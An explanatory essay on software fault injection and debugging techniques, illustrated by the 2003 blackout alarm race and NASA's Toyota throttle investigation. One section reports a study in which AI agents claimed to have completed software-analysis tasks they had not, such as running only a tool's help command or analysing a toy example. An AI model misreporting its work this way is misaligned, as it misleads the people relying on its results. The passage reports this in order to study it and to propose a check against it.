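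Random fault injection rarely produces the combinations of faults that cause failures. Lineage-driven fault injection, which Peter Alvaro and colleagues introduced in a program called Molly, searches for those combinations. It starts from a successful request and traces which services and messages contributed to the success. It then finds the smallest set of faults that would have blocked every route to success seen so far, and injects that set. Suppose a page gets its data from service A. If the request still succeeds through a backup, B, when A is switched off, the next experiment switches off both. In fault-tree terms, each set is a candidate minimal cut set, and running the system with those faults shows whether it is one.

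Alvaro and colleagues later adapted the method for Netflix. The request that starts the Netflix app involved about 100 services, and therefore 2^100 possible combinations of failed services, too many to test. They covered this request with about 200 experiments and found 11 new failures that could have stopped people from watching. The method depends on a complete trace, because it can't be used to choose faults in services missing from the trace.

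The tool *SequenceFI* (2026) addresses the timing of faults in microservices, the small programs that together make up many websites. Another tool, *CSnake* (2025), combines the results of separate injections to look for failures that keep themselves going. For example, if delays cause repeated requests in one experiment and repeated requests cause delays in another, the two could form a loop that continues after the original fault has gone.

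### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Roberto Natella and colleagues (2013) injected more than 3.8 million code faults into three real systems. Up to 72% of the faults were unrealistic in that the developers' ordinary tests consistently caught them, so they would have been unlikely to survive until release. The proportion varied with the fault's location in the program. *IBIR* (2020) therefore uses reports of real bugs to decide where to inject faults and what kind to inject.

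Another way to judge resemblance is to ask whether tests that catch injected faults also catch real ones. René Just and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults in five Java programs and found such a link for 73% of them. This supports using injected faults to compare test suites, but it leaves more than a quarter of real faults without a good imitation. Training a model on real bugs doesn't guarantee resemblance either. In the OpenStack experiments, the two models had the same training data, but on the 20 Nova functions they shared, their faults led to the same kind of failure only 55% of the time. They agreed 80% of the time on how far the damage spread, which suggests that the spread depends more on a fault's location than on its exact form.

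Popov and Strigini point out a related problem when one program checks another. How well the checker performs depends on which mistakes the main program actually contains, so the reliability of each program on its own isn't enough to predict how well the pair will perform.

The realism of injected faults matters more for percentages than for individual results. A coverage of 99% means little if the faults were unrealistic, but a single injected fault that reproduces a failure still proves that the system can fail in that way.

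### From a laboratory failure to the real one

An injected fault can reproduce a failure even if that fault was not present when the original failure happened. In 2010 David Gilbert, who taught automotive technology at Southern Illinois University, rewired the pedal circuit of a Toyota so that the engine raced and the car's computer recorded no trouble code. Exponent (2010), an engineering firm working for Toyota, replied that he had created this event in his laboratory and had not observed it in a car from an accident. The firm said the necessary sequence of faults was extraordinarily unlikely and would leave a "fingerprint" on the wiring.

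The point about the fingerprint is more useful, because others can check it by examining the wiring of cars that crashed. The claim that the sequence is improbable is harder to assess. With millions of cars on the road, even a very unlikely sequence may occur somewhere, and Exponent's client had an obvious interest in the answer. But Gilbert did not estimate the probability, so his demonstration established only that the failure was possible.

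### What a clean test is worth

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a test without failures that a failure can't happen. Suppose drivers report a failure once in 1.4 billion miles, a figure that comes up in the dispute over Toyota. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 billion miles without a failure to show that a repaired car fails less often. A hundred cars driving day and night at 60 miles an hour would take 80 years to cover that distance. A million-mile test is more realistic, but it would have only a 1 in 1,400 chance of producing the failure even if the car hadn't been repaired.

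Aircraft software has to meet even stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent ways around this. One is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

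The other approach is to have three teams write the program separately, then run all three versions and take the majority result. If each version failed once in a million executions, and they failed independently, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Better versions might fail together less often, but showing that would take as much testing as this approach was supposed to save. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

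*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion. A tester who initially considers every failure rate equally plausible should, after t hours without a failure, give the software only an even chance of surviving another t hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

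These limits apply to testing that relies on a failure occurring by chance. An investigator who suspects a specific combination of inputs can test it directly on a bench. If that combination makes the failure common there, a short series of attempts without a failure is good evidence that a repair worked, however rare the combination is on the road. But someone first has to identify the combination, which for a software fault usually means finding the relevant code.

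## Narrowing down the code that must be read

Finding the relevant code is much easier when developers can reproduce the failure on demand, because a computer can then repeat the counterfactual test thousands of times unattended. Each round reduces the amount of code that people have to read or slower tools have to analyse.

### Making a failure repeatable

A processor that runs the same program with the same inputs and timing does almost exactly the same thing every time, so if a failure comes and goes, something must have differed between the runs. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, by Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, distinguishes variation in the values that reach the program from outside, such as the time of day, from variation in the order of events inside it. The order can vary because most large programs have several threads, which are sequences of instructions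 that run side by side, and the operating system decides from moment to moment which of them proceeds.

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a record and replay tool built at Mozilla to debug the Firefox browser. While a program runs, rr saves what the operating system returns to it and the exact points at which execution switches from one thread to another. During replay, rr supplies the saved values and switches threads at the same points, so the program's memory goes through the same changes as before. An engineer who finds a bad value when the program crashes can step backwards to the instruction that wrote it.

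In four of five trials, recording with rr less than doubled the running time. The fifth, which compiled a program using thousands of short-lived processes, took almost eight times as long with recording, partly because rr lets only one thread run at a time. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) proposes recording only how threads take turns and exchange messages, which adds less overhead but controls less of the variation. Replay can also work in very large systems. *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems* (Sundmark, Thane and colleagues, 2003) describes its use on an industrial robot controller with millions of lines of code. But the recorder has to be running when the failure happens, and it usually isn't running before an accident.

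Timing faults are especially hard to reproduce without a recording. Suppose two threads add alarms to a shared list. Each reads a marker to find the next free position, writes its alarm there, and moves the marker forward by one. If both read the marker before either moves it, they write to the same position and one alarm is lost. Programmers call this a race condition. It may occur only if the threads read the marker within a few millionths of a second of each other. If an engineer adds a line of code to log what is happening, the extra work slows one thread down and the fault no longer occurs. Programmers call a fault that disappears when someone tries to observe it a Heisenbug, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

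Musuvathi and colleagues built Chess, a tool that controls how threads are scheduled and tries one order after another. It can't try them all, since two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways and three such threads in more than five trillion. Chess therefore starts with orders that have few forced interruptions, because a few in the right places are enough to expose many timing faults. At Microsoft, a test of a software library had hung one night after many months without trouble. Chess made it hang in just over twenty seconds, on the 6,737th order it tried, and could then repeat that order on demand.

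### Searching by halving

If an older version of the program works, the change that broke it was made after that version. Suppose there have been 1,000 changes since then. An engineer tests the version after change 500. If it fails, the faulty change is among the first 500, and if it works, among the last 500. Each test halves the number of changes left to check, so ten tests are enough (2^10 = 1,024). This method is called bisection, and common version control tools can do it automatically.

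Bisection assumes that the failure, once introduced, stays in every later version, and that each test gives the right answer. Intermittent failures can violate the second assumption. If a bad version fails in only one run out of ten, a single clean run is weak evidence that a version is good. To keep the risk of an error anywhere in the ten steps below about 5%, the engineer needs 51 clean runs before accepting a version as good, because the chance that a bad version passes all 51 is 0.9^51, or just under 0.5%. The whole search may then take about 500 runs, which is feasible overnight if each run takes a minute.

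The result of bisection also depends on what the engineer holds fixed. Bisecting CrowdStrike's sensor versions with the July rule held fixed would presumably have led to the February release, while bisecting the rule files with the sensor held fixed would have led to the July rule. Both changes pass the counterfactual test, but only the February release contains the code that needed repair.

### Delta debugging

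Halving breaks down when a failure needs two things at once and they fall in different halves. Delta debugging, which Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes in detail, handles this case. It takes an input that makes a program fail and removes as much of it as possible while the failure persists:

1. Cut the input into n parts, starting with two, and test each part alone. If one part makes the program fail, keep only that part and start again with n = 2.
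2. Otherwise, test the input with each part left out in turn. If the program still fails, discard that part for good and continue with the remaining n − 1 parts, or with two if only one would remain.
3. Otherwise, double n, so that the parts get smaller, and go back to step 1.
4. Stop when every part is a single piece and none of them can go.

Suppose a program crashes on a settings file with eight lines, and the crash needs both line 3 and line 6. The search goes as follows, leaving out repeated tests.

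| Test | Lines kept | Outcome | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–4; 5–8 | Both work | Cut into quarters |
| 3–6 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | All work | Leave out one quarter at a time |
| 7 | 3–8 | Crash | Discard lines 1–2 |
| 8 | 3–4 and 7–8 | Works | Put 5–6 back, leave out 7–8 |
| 9 | 3–6 | Crash | Discard 7–8, cut the rest into single lines |
| 10–13 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | All work | Leave out one line at a time |
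| 14 | 4–6 | Works | Put 3 back, leave out 4 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 6 | Crash | Discard 4 |
| 16 | 3 and 6 | Crash | Stop, since neither line crashes the program alone |

Deleting the eight lines one by one would have taken only eight tests, so delta debugging is a poor choice for an input this small. Its advantage appears with larger inputs. When a single piece causes the failure and every part containing it fails, delta debugging needs at most 2 · log₂(n) tests. In the worst case it needs n² + 3n. For a web page of 896 lines, that is about 20 tests at best and about 805,000 at worst. Zeller used the algorithm on a page of that length that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed, and it cut the page to one line in 57 tests. It also reduced the 95 mouse and keyboard actions in the bug report to the three needed to cause the crash.

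With random characters as input, the number of tests varied widely. For one program, the algorithm reduced a million characters to a single character in 24 tests. For another, it reached 2,122 characters after 494 tests, then ran more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character.

The result is minimal only in the sense that no single piece can be removed without losing the failure. Removing two pieces together might leave a smaller input that still causes it. A more serious risk for an investigator is that the search ends with an input that crashes the program for a different reason, which can happen if the test checks only for a crash. In one of Zeller's trials, 1,000 random characters shrank to two or three. When the test also required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, with the same functions active, more than fifty characters remained. An accident investigator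 should use the stricter test, even though it leaves more input to explain.

Delta debugging works on settings and code changes as well as inputs, so it can find two changes that cause a failure only when combined. Someone must still work out which lines mishandle the minimal input.

### Ranking lines by the tests that run them

Spectrum-based fault localisation points at the lines themselves. A tool records which lines each test runs, and gives a high score to lines that run often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones. A widely used formula is the Ochiai score:

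score = ef / √((ef + nf) · (ef + ep))

Here ef is the number of failing tests that run the line, nf is the number of failing tests that do not, and ep is the number of passing tests that run it. Suppose two tests fail and eight pass. A line run by both failing tests and one passing test scores 2/√(2 · 3) = 0.82. A line run by all ten tests scores 2/√(2 · 10) = 0.45. The score is the geometric mean of the fraction of failing tests that run the line and the fraction of tests running the line that fail. For the higher-scoring line, these fractions are 100% and 67%.

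This measures association, not cause. A line that prints an error message runs only when something has already gone wrong, so it may get a perfect score without causing the failure. Lines that always run together get the same score. The method also needs a good set of passing and failing tests, but an accident may leave only one failing run.

Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, tested such rankings on real faults. They took ten published claims that one technique was better than another. On 2,995 artificial faults, seven of the ten held up, although only three of the differences were large enough to matter. On 310 real faults, none held up. Four results reversed, and the other six differences were not statistically significant. One of the techniques alters each line and checks whether any test's outcome changes, which sounds closer to a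 counterfactual test. It beat Ochiai on artificial faults but did worse on real ones.

Any method that points at lines also has difficulty with real faults. According to Pearson and colleagues, 76% of real fixes involve several statements, and 30% only add code, so there is no faulty line to find. Success is usually measured by the share of the program that someone would have to read, going down the list, before reaching the fault. This measure can mislead, because even 1% of a million-line program is 10,000 lines, or 50 hours of reading at 200 lines an hour.

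People also don't read such lists from top to bottom. Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), gave programmers one fault in a Tetris game and one in NanoXML, a program for reading structured text files. Only some had a ranked list. The list helped the stronger programmers with the easier Tetris fault but made no clear difference with NanoXML. Moving the faulty line up or down the list made no significant difference either. *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* points out that successful programmers jumped around the list. Seeing the faulty line is often not enough to recognise the fault, because the line makes sense only to someone who knows what the surrounding code is supposed to do. The study is small, with only two faults, but this explanation seems right, and it applies even more strongly to an outsider reading the code for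 the first time.

Language models can explain a fault as well as locate it. In AutoFL, a method by Sungmin Kang and colleagues, a model starts from a failing test, requests the parts of the program it needs, and names a suspect. The tool repeats this several times and ranks suspects by how often the model names them. By 2026, localisation had largely become one step in the work of coding agents, which search a program, edit it and rerun its tests. By late 2025, the best agents resolved about four-fifths of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real reports from Python projects. This is a far stronger result than a ranked list, because an agent must find a suitable place to intervene before it can repair a fault. But the projects are public, and their fixes may have been in the training data. An accident investigator often works with private code, unusual hardware and a vaguer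 description of the failure. The agent's explanation may also be wrong even when its repair stops the failure, so it still needs checking against facts that the agent did not use.

### Reading what remains

Running a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried. For the most critical code, investigators can use tools that analyze many possible runs at once. NASA's engineers used several on Toyota's throttle software, each of which can prove something useful under certain assumptions.

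| Method | What it can prove | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Program slicing | Code outside the slice cannot affect the chosen value | The tool knows every way one statement can affect another |
| Static analysis, if designed to miss nothing | The code has no fault of the listed kinds, on any input | The compiler and hardware follow the tool's rules |
| Model checking | No sequence of steps in the model reaches a forbidden state | The model keeps everything that matters about the program |
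| Worst-case timing analysis | Every task finishes before its deadline | Loop limits, processor model and task frequencies are right |

Mark Weiser introduced program slicing around 1980. The analyst picks a value, such as the heater setting in the furnace controller, and the tool keeps only the statements that could affect it. This automates the hardest part of building a software fault tree, working out what code the analyst may ignore. But when a statement writes to an address that the program calculates as it runs, a tool designed not to miss anything has to treat many variables as possibly changed, and the slice grows. David Binkley and colleagues sliced 43 C programs and found that the average slice contained nearly a third of the program. At that rate, a slice of a 280,000-line program would contain about 85,000 lines, which would take ten weeks to read instead of the eight months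 needed for the whole program. A dynamic slice, which includes only statements that affected the value in one recorded run, is usually much smaller. It doesn't show what could affect the value in other runs, but an investigator who has a recording of the failure may not need that information.

Static analysis looks for specific kinds of fault, such as reading past the end of a list. No tool can do this perfectly for every possible program, so its designers must accept missed faults, false alarms or both. False alarms quickly outnumber correct warnings. Suppose a program has a million places where a fault could occur, and 50 contain one. A tool that flags all 50 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about 1,050 warnings, fewer than one in twenty of them correct. Checking them at 15 minutes each takes about 260 hours. The makers of Coverity, a commercial analyser, wrote in 2010 that users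 tended to ignore the tool once more than about 30% of its warnings were false.

An analyser can raise fewer false alarms if it only has to handle one kind of program. In 2003 Astrée checked 132,000 lines of flight-control software for the Airbus A340 without a false alarm, after its designers had tuned it to that kind of program. An investigator can't choose the program after an accident, but can look only at warnings relevant to the failure. If a heater stayed on, for example, the investigator can ignore warnings about code outside the heater's slice, because that code couldn't have affected it.

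Model checking is better suited to faults in the order of events, such as races. The analyst writes a simplified version of the program, or extracts one with a tool, and specifies a state that should never occur, such as two threads writing to the same list at once. The model checker explores every reachable state. If it finds the specified state, it prints the steps that lead to it, and engineers can try those steps on a test bench.

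The difficulty is the number of states. Ten components with ten states each have up to ten billion combinations, which a checker could explore in about three hours at a million states a second. Adding a single 32-bit counter multiplies the total by 4.3 billion, and the search could then take more than a million years. Analysts therefore leave out details, for example by replacing the furnace's exact temperature with "below 900" and "above 900". Modern checkers avoid much repetition, but a search that finds no failure still proves only that the simplified model is safe.

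Timing analysis deals with programs that compute the right answer too late. The tool finds the longest path through each task, using limits on how often loops repeat and a model of the processor, and the analyst checks whether all tasks can still meet their deadlines. Suppose task A runs every 5 milliseconds for at most 2 milliseconds, and has priority over task B, which needs 4 milliseconds of work in every 10. B runs for 3 milliseconds before A interrupts it, then finishes at the 8-millisecond mark. But if A can take 3.5 milliseconds, B gets only 1.5 before the interruption and 1.5 after, and misses its deadline. Someone measuring A on a bench might never see it take 3.5 milliseconds, because the longest path may need a rare combination of inputs.

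### The alarm fault behind the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy monitored its grid with GE's XA/21 system. Alarms were supposed to alert the control room when a power line went out of service. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces how they failed. The last valid alarm came at 14:14. The alarm process then stalled, and unprocessed data piled up until its buffers overflowed. At 14:41 the main server failed. A backup took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm process, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed that every expected process was running. The alarms were still frozen, but the technicians did not check with the operators.

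The operators didn't know that they had no alarms, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was fine. They discounted callers who told them otherwise while three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down.

*Tracking the Blackout bug* (The Register, 2004) describes the search for the fault in GE's XA/21 system. One early suspect was Blaster, a computer worm that had begun to spread three days before the blackout. XA/21 did not run on Windows, so Blaster could not have infected it, but GE did not immediately rule out that the worm had played some part. About half a dozen GE employees, working with the utility and outside consultants, went through the alarm program, which had about a million of the system's four million lines. At a careful reviewer's pace of 200 lines an hour, reading the program would take 5,000 hours. Six people working 60 hours a week for eight weeks have fewer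 than 2,900 hours, so they can hardly have read all of it at that pace.

They found the fault about eight weeks after the blackout, in a laboratory in Florida. They added deliberate delays to the code while feeding alarms to the program, and eventually reproduced the crash. For a few milliseconds, two processes could both get permission to write to the same data. When both wrote at once, they corrupted the data, and the alarm program went into an endless loop.

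A rough calculation shows why the delays helped. If two processes each use the shared data at random times, r times a second on average and for w seconds each time, they collide about 2 · w · r² times a second. If each process uses the data once an hour for a millisecond, they collide about once in 1.8 million hours. If engineers stretch each use to a tenth of a second and send enough alarms that each process uses the data once every ten seconds, they collide about every eight minutes. These numbers are invented, but in general the collision rate is proportional to the length of each use multiplied by the square of how often each process uses the data.

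The delays added in the laboratory changed only the timing of events, and nothing in the original program prevented events from happening in the same order. The experiment therefore showed that the race could have silenced the alarms, though not how likely that was. The case that it did so on 14 August rests on how well the endless loop fits the stalled process and the overflowing buffers.

GE's manager Mike Unum told The Register that the system had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault, and he doubted that more testing would have revealed it. He is probably right about ordinary testing. The three million hours are a weaker defence than they sound, though, because more than 100 utilities used the system. If the fault occurred once in three million hours, 100 copies running continuously would produce a failure about every three and a half years. A tool like Chess,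 which tests unlikely orders of events, might have had a better chance of finding the fault, but only if someone had first isolated the two processes in a small test.

Finding the race did not settle what caused the blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which set reliability standards for the grid, rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blamed the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. The joint Task Force pointed out that FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn operators when the alarm system itself stopped. Such an alarm would have alerted them to any fault that stalled the process, without anyone having to find the race first. GE sent a patch to all its XA/21 customers, but it removed only this fault.

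### AI agents that run the tools

Analysis tools are hard to set up on an unfamiliar program, which is one reason investigators and developers use them less than they could. Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) tested whether AI agents can set them up in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*. They combined seven tools with ten open-source programs to make 35 tasks. The tools included static analysers, a profiler, and AFL++, which repeatedly runs a program on altered inputs. An agent had to install the tool, build the program, run the analysis and produce evidence that it had worked. The researchers tested four agents, each with four language models, and checked the results by hand.

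| Agent | Tasks it claimed to have solved | Tasks it had solved |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 78% | 10% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 97% | 37% |
| ExecutionAgent | 57% | 57% |
| AnalysisAgent | 91% | 79% |

These figures are averages over the four models. The claims come from three runs and the checked results from one, so small gaps between them mean little, but some gaps are large. Mini-SWE-Agent is one of the leading open agents on SWE-benchVerified, yet most of the analyses it reported as complete were incomplete. Some agents ran only the tool's help command, or analysed a toy example instead of the program. AnalysisAgent, which Bouzenia and colleagues designed for these tasks, solved 33 of the 35 tasks with its best model.

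The team traced the causes of 182 failed runs, some of which had several. In 73 runs, the agent used the tool wrongly, for example with the wrong options or input format. In 67, it got stuck installing the tool or building the program. In 42, the agent's software could not interpret the model's output. 34 ran out of time or budget, and 21 produced an incorrect result. Long logs were a major obstacle. In a separate trial, AnalysisAgent solved 89% of the tasks when its software cut the logs down to likely error messages, and 51% when the model received them whole. Removing the step in which a second model call checks the evidence reduced success to 69%.

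Longer runs with AnalysisAgent's setups found two faults that nobody had reported. One made the network scanner masscan crash on a malformed settings file. The other made radare2, a tool for examining compiled programs, get some arithmetic wrong. Still, the benchmark required a meaningful analysis but not a thorough one, and in the short standard runs AFL++ typically reached less than half a percent of the program's code. The four models were relatively cheap, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably solve more of the tasks.

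For an investigator, the false claims matter more than the overall success rate, because a tool produces the same empty list of warnings whether it found nothing in the suspect code or never examined it. An investigator who trusts the agent's claim could close a branch of the fault tree that no analysis has touched. Fault injection is a simple safeguard. The investigator plants a known fault of the relevant kind in the suspect code, reruns the agent's setup, and accepts the earlier clean result only if the tool reports the planted fault.

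## The Toyota throttle investigation

In the dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle, investigators applied nearly all of these methods to one program, and much of the record is public. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because their accelerator pedals could stick or catch on a floor mat. Many drivers described sudden acceleration that neither defect seemed to explain, and members of Congress asked whether the electronics were to blame. In March 2010 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, enlisted NASA to find out.

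In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which controls how much air the engine gets and therefore how much power it produces. From model year 2002, the Toyota Camry instead used sensors at the pedal, a computer, and a motor that turned the valve. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) examined whether this system had weaknesses that could cause unintended acceleration, and whether they could realistically do so in ordinary use. The team of 33 engineers and scientists included Gerard Holzmann, who developed the Spin model checker. The team concentrated on the 2005 Camry, and Toyota gave them drawings, source code and meetings with its engineers.

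### What the complaints could show

Between 2000 and 2010, NHTSA received 426,911 complaints from vehicle owners about all makes. Reviewers classed 9,698 of them as reports of unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those (31%) concerned Toyotas. That was well above Toyota's share of the cars on American roads, but people who file complaints are not a random sample of drivers. NASA found that reports about Toyotas jumped when the press covered a new investigation in March 2004, and again around the October 2009 recall and the congressional hearings that followed. Reports about other manufacturers' cars, which Toyota's electronics can't have caused, also rose after the Toyota publicity.

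Across Toyota's range, NASA saw no consistent rise in owner reports when a model switched to the electronic throttle. Some models had slightly more reports afterwards and some had fewer. Reports about the Camry did rise, from about 29 per model year to about 92. Owners filed 114 reports about the four model years with a cable throttle (1998 to 2001) and 831 about the nine with an electronic throttle (2002 to 2010), but the newer cars were also the ones in the news. The team concluded that voluntary reports are useful for learning about symptoms but may not support estimates of how often something happens.

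Six reviewers read the 831 Camry reports for symptoms, with at least three reading each one. About 540 reports described strong acceleration of unknown cause, often while parking or at low speed, and often with brakes that seemed not to work. The brakes are a separate hydraulic system, and the team found no electrical path by which the throttle electronics could disable them. But engine vacuum multiplies the driver's force on the brake pedal about fivefold, and a driver who pumps the brakes with the throttle wide open uses up that vacuum. Tests on a Camry showed that the brakes could still slow the car without vacuum assistance if the throttle was no more than about 25 degrees above its idle position. So the team was looking for something that could open the throttle further than that, leave no trouble code (the computer's stored record of a detected fault), and then go away.

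### From the fault tree to the test bench

The team's fault tree started from high engine power and split according to whether the computer registered the pedal as pressed. When the computer registers the pedal as released, it cuts the fuel above 2,500 revolutions a minute, whatever the position of the throttle valve. A fault on that side of the tree therefore has to open the throttle and prevent the fuel cut. A fishbone diagram listed possible causes in nine areas, such as the pedal, the power supply and the software, but did not cover individual parts.

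With the tree, the team could set aside most of the functions that move the throttle. Cruise control can accelerate the car by only 0.06 g, gear changes can add only 5 degrees of throttle, and idle control can add about 15. In the 2005 Camry, stability control can only close the throttle. But the software itself enforces several of these limits, so they rule out a function only if the software is working. Two routes to a large opening remained:

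- Both pedal sensors fail in a way that imitates a driver pressing the pedal.
- The main processor's software opens the throttle by itself, keeps fuel and ignition running normally, and escapes every check.

To study the first route, engineers connected a real pedal, engine computer and throttle on a bench and added electrical faults. The pedal's two sensors give voltages about 0.8 volts apart, and the computer stores a trouble code if the difference is too far from that. With carefully chosen resistances, they could produce a pair of faults that opened the throttle fully without storing a code. This confirmed David Gilbert's earlier demonstration, using a rewired pedal, that such a failure is possible.

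NASA's main argument against it as an explanation for the complaints was the lack of near misses. Only about 7% of the possible voltage pairs look like a hard press of the pedal, while 86% trigger a code. There are also 21 simple ways to break or short the pedal's six wires, and for most of the double faults only two of them will do, for each fault. If all these possibilities were equally likely and independent, a random pair of faults would imitate a hard press with this probability:

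0.07 × (2/21)² ≈ 0.0006

That is about one pair in 1,600, before considering that the two faults usually have to begin within half a second of each other. If double faults had caused all 540 complaints, there should have been more than 800,000 detected pedal faults. Toyota's warranty records for the Camry contained 348 of the relevant codes.

The assumption of independence is crude, and a shared cause such as moisture could make the required pair of faults much more likely. Warranty records also miss most repairs after 36,000 miles, and in cars from 2007 on, which have magnetic pedal sensors, the first fault can persist without setting a code. Even so, these gaps seem unlikely to explain a shortfall of more than a thousandfold. The double fault is therefore a poor explanation for most of the complaints, but it could still account for a handful.

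### Six cars from people who had complained

NHTSA obtained six Camrys from owners who had reported unintended acceleration. One owner had described the same failure on ten occasions. The engineers found none of the electrical paths that a double pedal fault would need, and they could not identify any Toyota that naturally and repeatedly reproduced a large throttle opening. These findings ruled out a permanent defect of that kind in the six cars but did little to rule out an intermittent one. None of the six was from model year 2005, the year whose software the team examined.

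NASA tested the same cars for interference with radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 for European certification and up to 100 in Toyota's internal tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened. A throttle did open in one test, when engineers separated the two pedal signal wires from their bundle and injected a strong signal into both. The engine revved to 5,000 revolutions a minute in neutral, with no trouble code. The effect peaked at 500 cycles a second, the rate at which the computer samples the pedal, and stopped when the signal stopped. The result deserved attention because the throttle motor runs on pulses of about that frequency, but the team found no source in the car strong enough to reproduce the effect. The tests made outside radio interference an unlikely cause, but the team did not examine accessories that owners had added, such as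 remote starters.

### The pedal with tin whiskers

The most tangible evidence came from an owner who had kept her car's faulty pedal. Its two signal outputs should have been isolated, but a resistance of only about 248 ohms connected them. The team took the pedal apart and found that a tin whisker had caused the short. Tin whiskers are thin metal crystals that can grow spontaneously from tin-plated surfaces. This one was 1.9 millimetres long and less than two thousandths of a millimetre thick. A second whisker, about 1.5 millimetres long, was growing from a 5-volt terminal next to one of the signal terminals but had not touched anything.

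The team reproduced the short on a 2005 Camry. If it appeared while someone was driving, the computer stored a code, turned on the warning light and limited the throttle, as designed. After the car was restarted, a quick press of the pedal still gave limited power, but a slow press made the throttle hesitate and then jump to about 15 degrees. The driver could then open it fully, and the computer no longer closed it when the driver braked. Disconnecting the battery erased the code, which then did not return. In every case the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal.

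This pedal could not have caused the accelerations that drivers described, because the engine still responded to the driver's foot. But it showed that half of the double fault had occurred in a customer's car, and that the computer could then stop detecting it. If the second whisker had also made contact, it could have caused the other half. NASA calculated that a current of about 5 milliamps would then flow through that whisker, close to the current that melts a whisker of that size, so the contact might have destroyed the evidence that it had happened. The engineers found whiskers in two other pedals of the same type. NHTSA then checked data from 188 cars that drivers had complained about and found no proof of a second fault in them. The magnetic pedals in newer Camrys were better protected against whiskers.

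### More than 280,000 lines of code

For the second route, the team spent four months on the engine software, working at Toyota facilities in California with interpreters and a rough machine translation of the Japanese documents. They looked for coding mistakes, flawed logic, tasks that interfered with each other, and gaps in the protection against faults. (A task is a part of the program that the operating system starts and stops separately from the rest.)

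The team ran three static analysers, Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno, and found no defect that could open the throttle by itself. Toyota wrote its code to an in-house standard that ordinary tools were not designed for, so the team also needed special checks and manual inspection. The result covers only the kinds of defect that the tools and inspectors looked for.

The software appendix to NASA's report lists six parts of the program that the team modelled in Spin, including the routine that learns the pedal's resting position and the one that reads the sensors. The models covered bad sequences of events within those parts, but not sequences that involved the rest of the program.

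The Matlab models covered the control logic, and engineers checked them against simulators and cars. In one experiment, they tried 258,048 combinations of inputs to the idle control, and it never commanded more than 11.6 degrees of throttle. This is good evidence that the logic is sound when it runs as written, but the experiment could not test what happens if something else corrupts the program's memory.

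The team calculated worst-case timing with a tool called aiT and analysed measurements at engine speeds of up to 9,000 revolutions a minute, because the computer has more to do when the engine runs faster. They found no missed deadline that would explain the complaints, although the appendix lists timing work still to be done.

The team tested on a car only those code paths where an error could arise, affect the throttle, leave no diagnostic trouble code and persist. Requiring the error to persist excluded many paths, because the software refreshes most sensor and control data at least every 16 milliseconds, so a corrupted value would soon disappear. Excluding them is reasonable as long as the task that refreshes the value is still running. NASA reported that it found no place where corrupting a single variable would cause unintended acceleration, and that it could not engineer a test of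 the software scenario.

### "The verdict is in"

NASA treated both routes as hypothetical and concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings in the complaints. But it added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur", and that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove a modern car's software free of errors. Toyota's system tests from 2005 to 2010 covered 35 million miles, so they had only about a 2.5% chance of encountering a failure that drivers reported once per 1.4 billion miles.

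The reports came out on 8 February 2011. In the press release, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced that "there is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". LaHood presented a failure to find a cause as a finding that none existed. In the same release, NASA's Michael Kirsch said only that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic cause.

The regulator also had evidence for other causes. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) attributes most of the low-speed incidents in which the brakes seemed to fail to drivers who pressed the accelerator by mistake. In 2010 its investigators inspected cars after alleged incidents and read their event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash. Except in one case, where a pedal was trapped, the data indicated that the driver was pressing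 the accelerator and either not braking or braking only in the last second or so. NHTSA blamed floor mats for the rarer, longer episodes at high speed.

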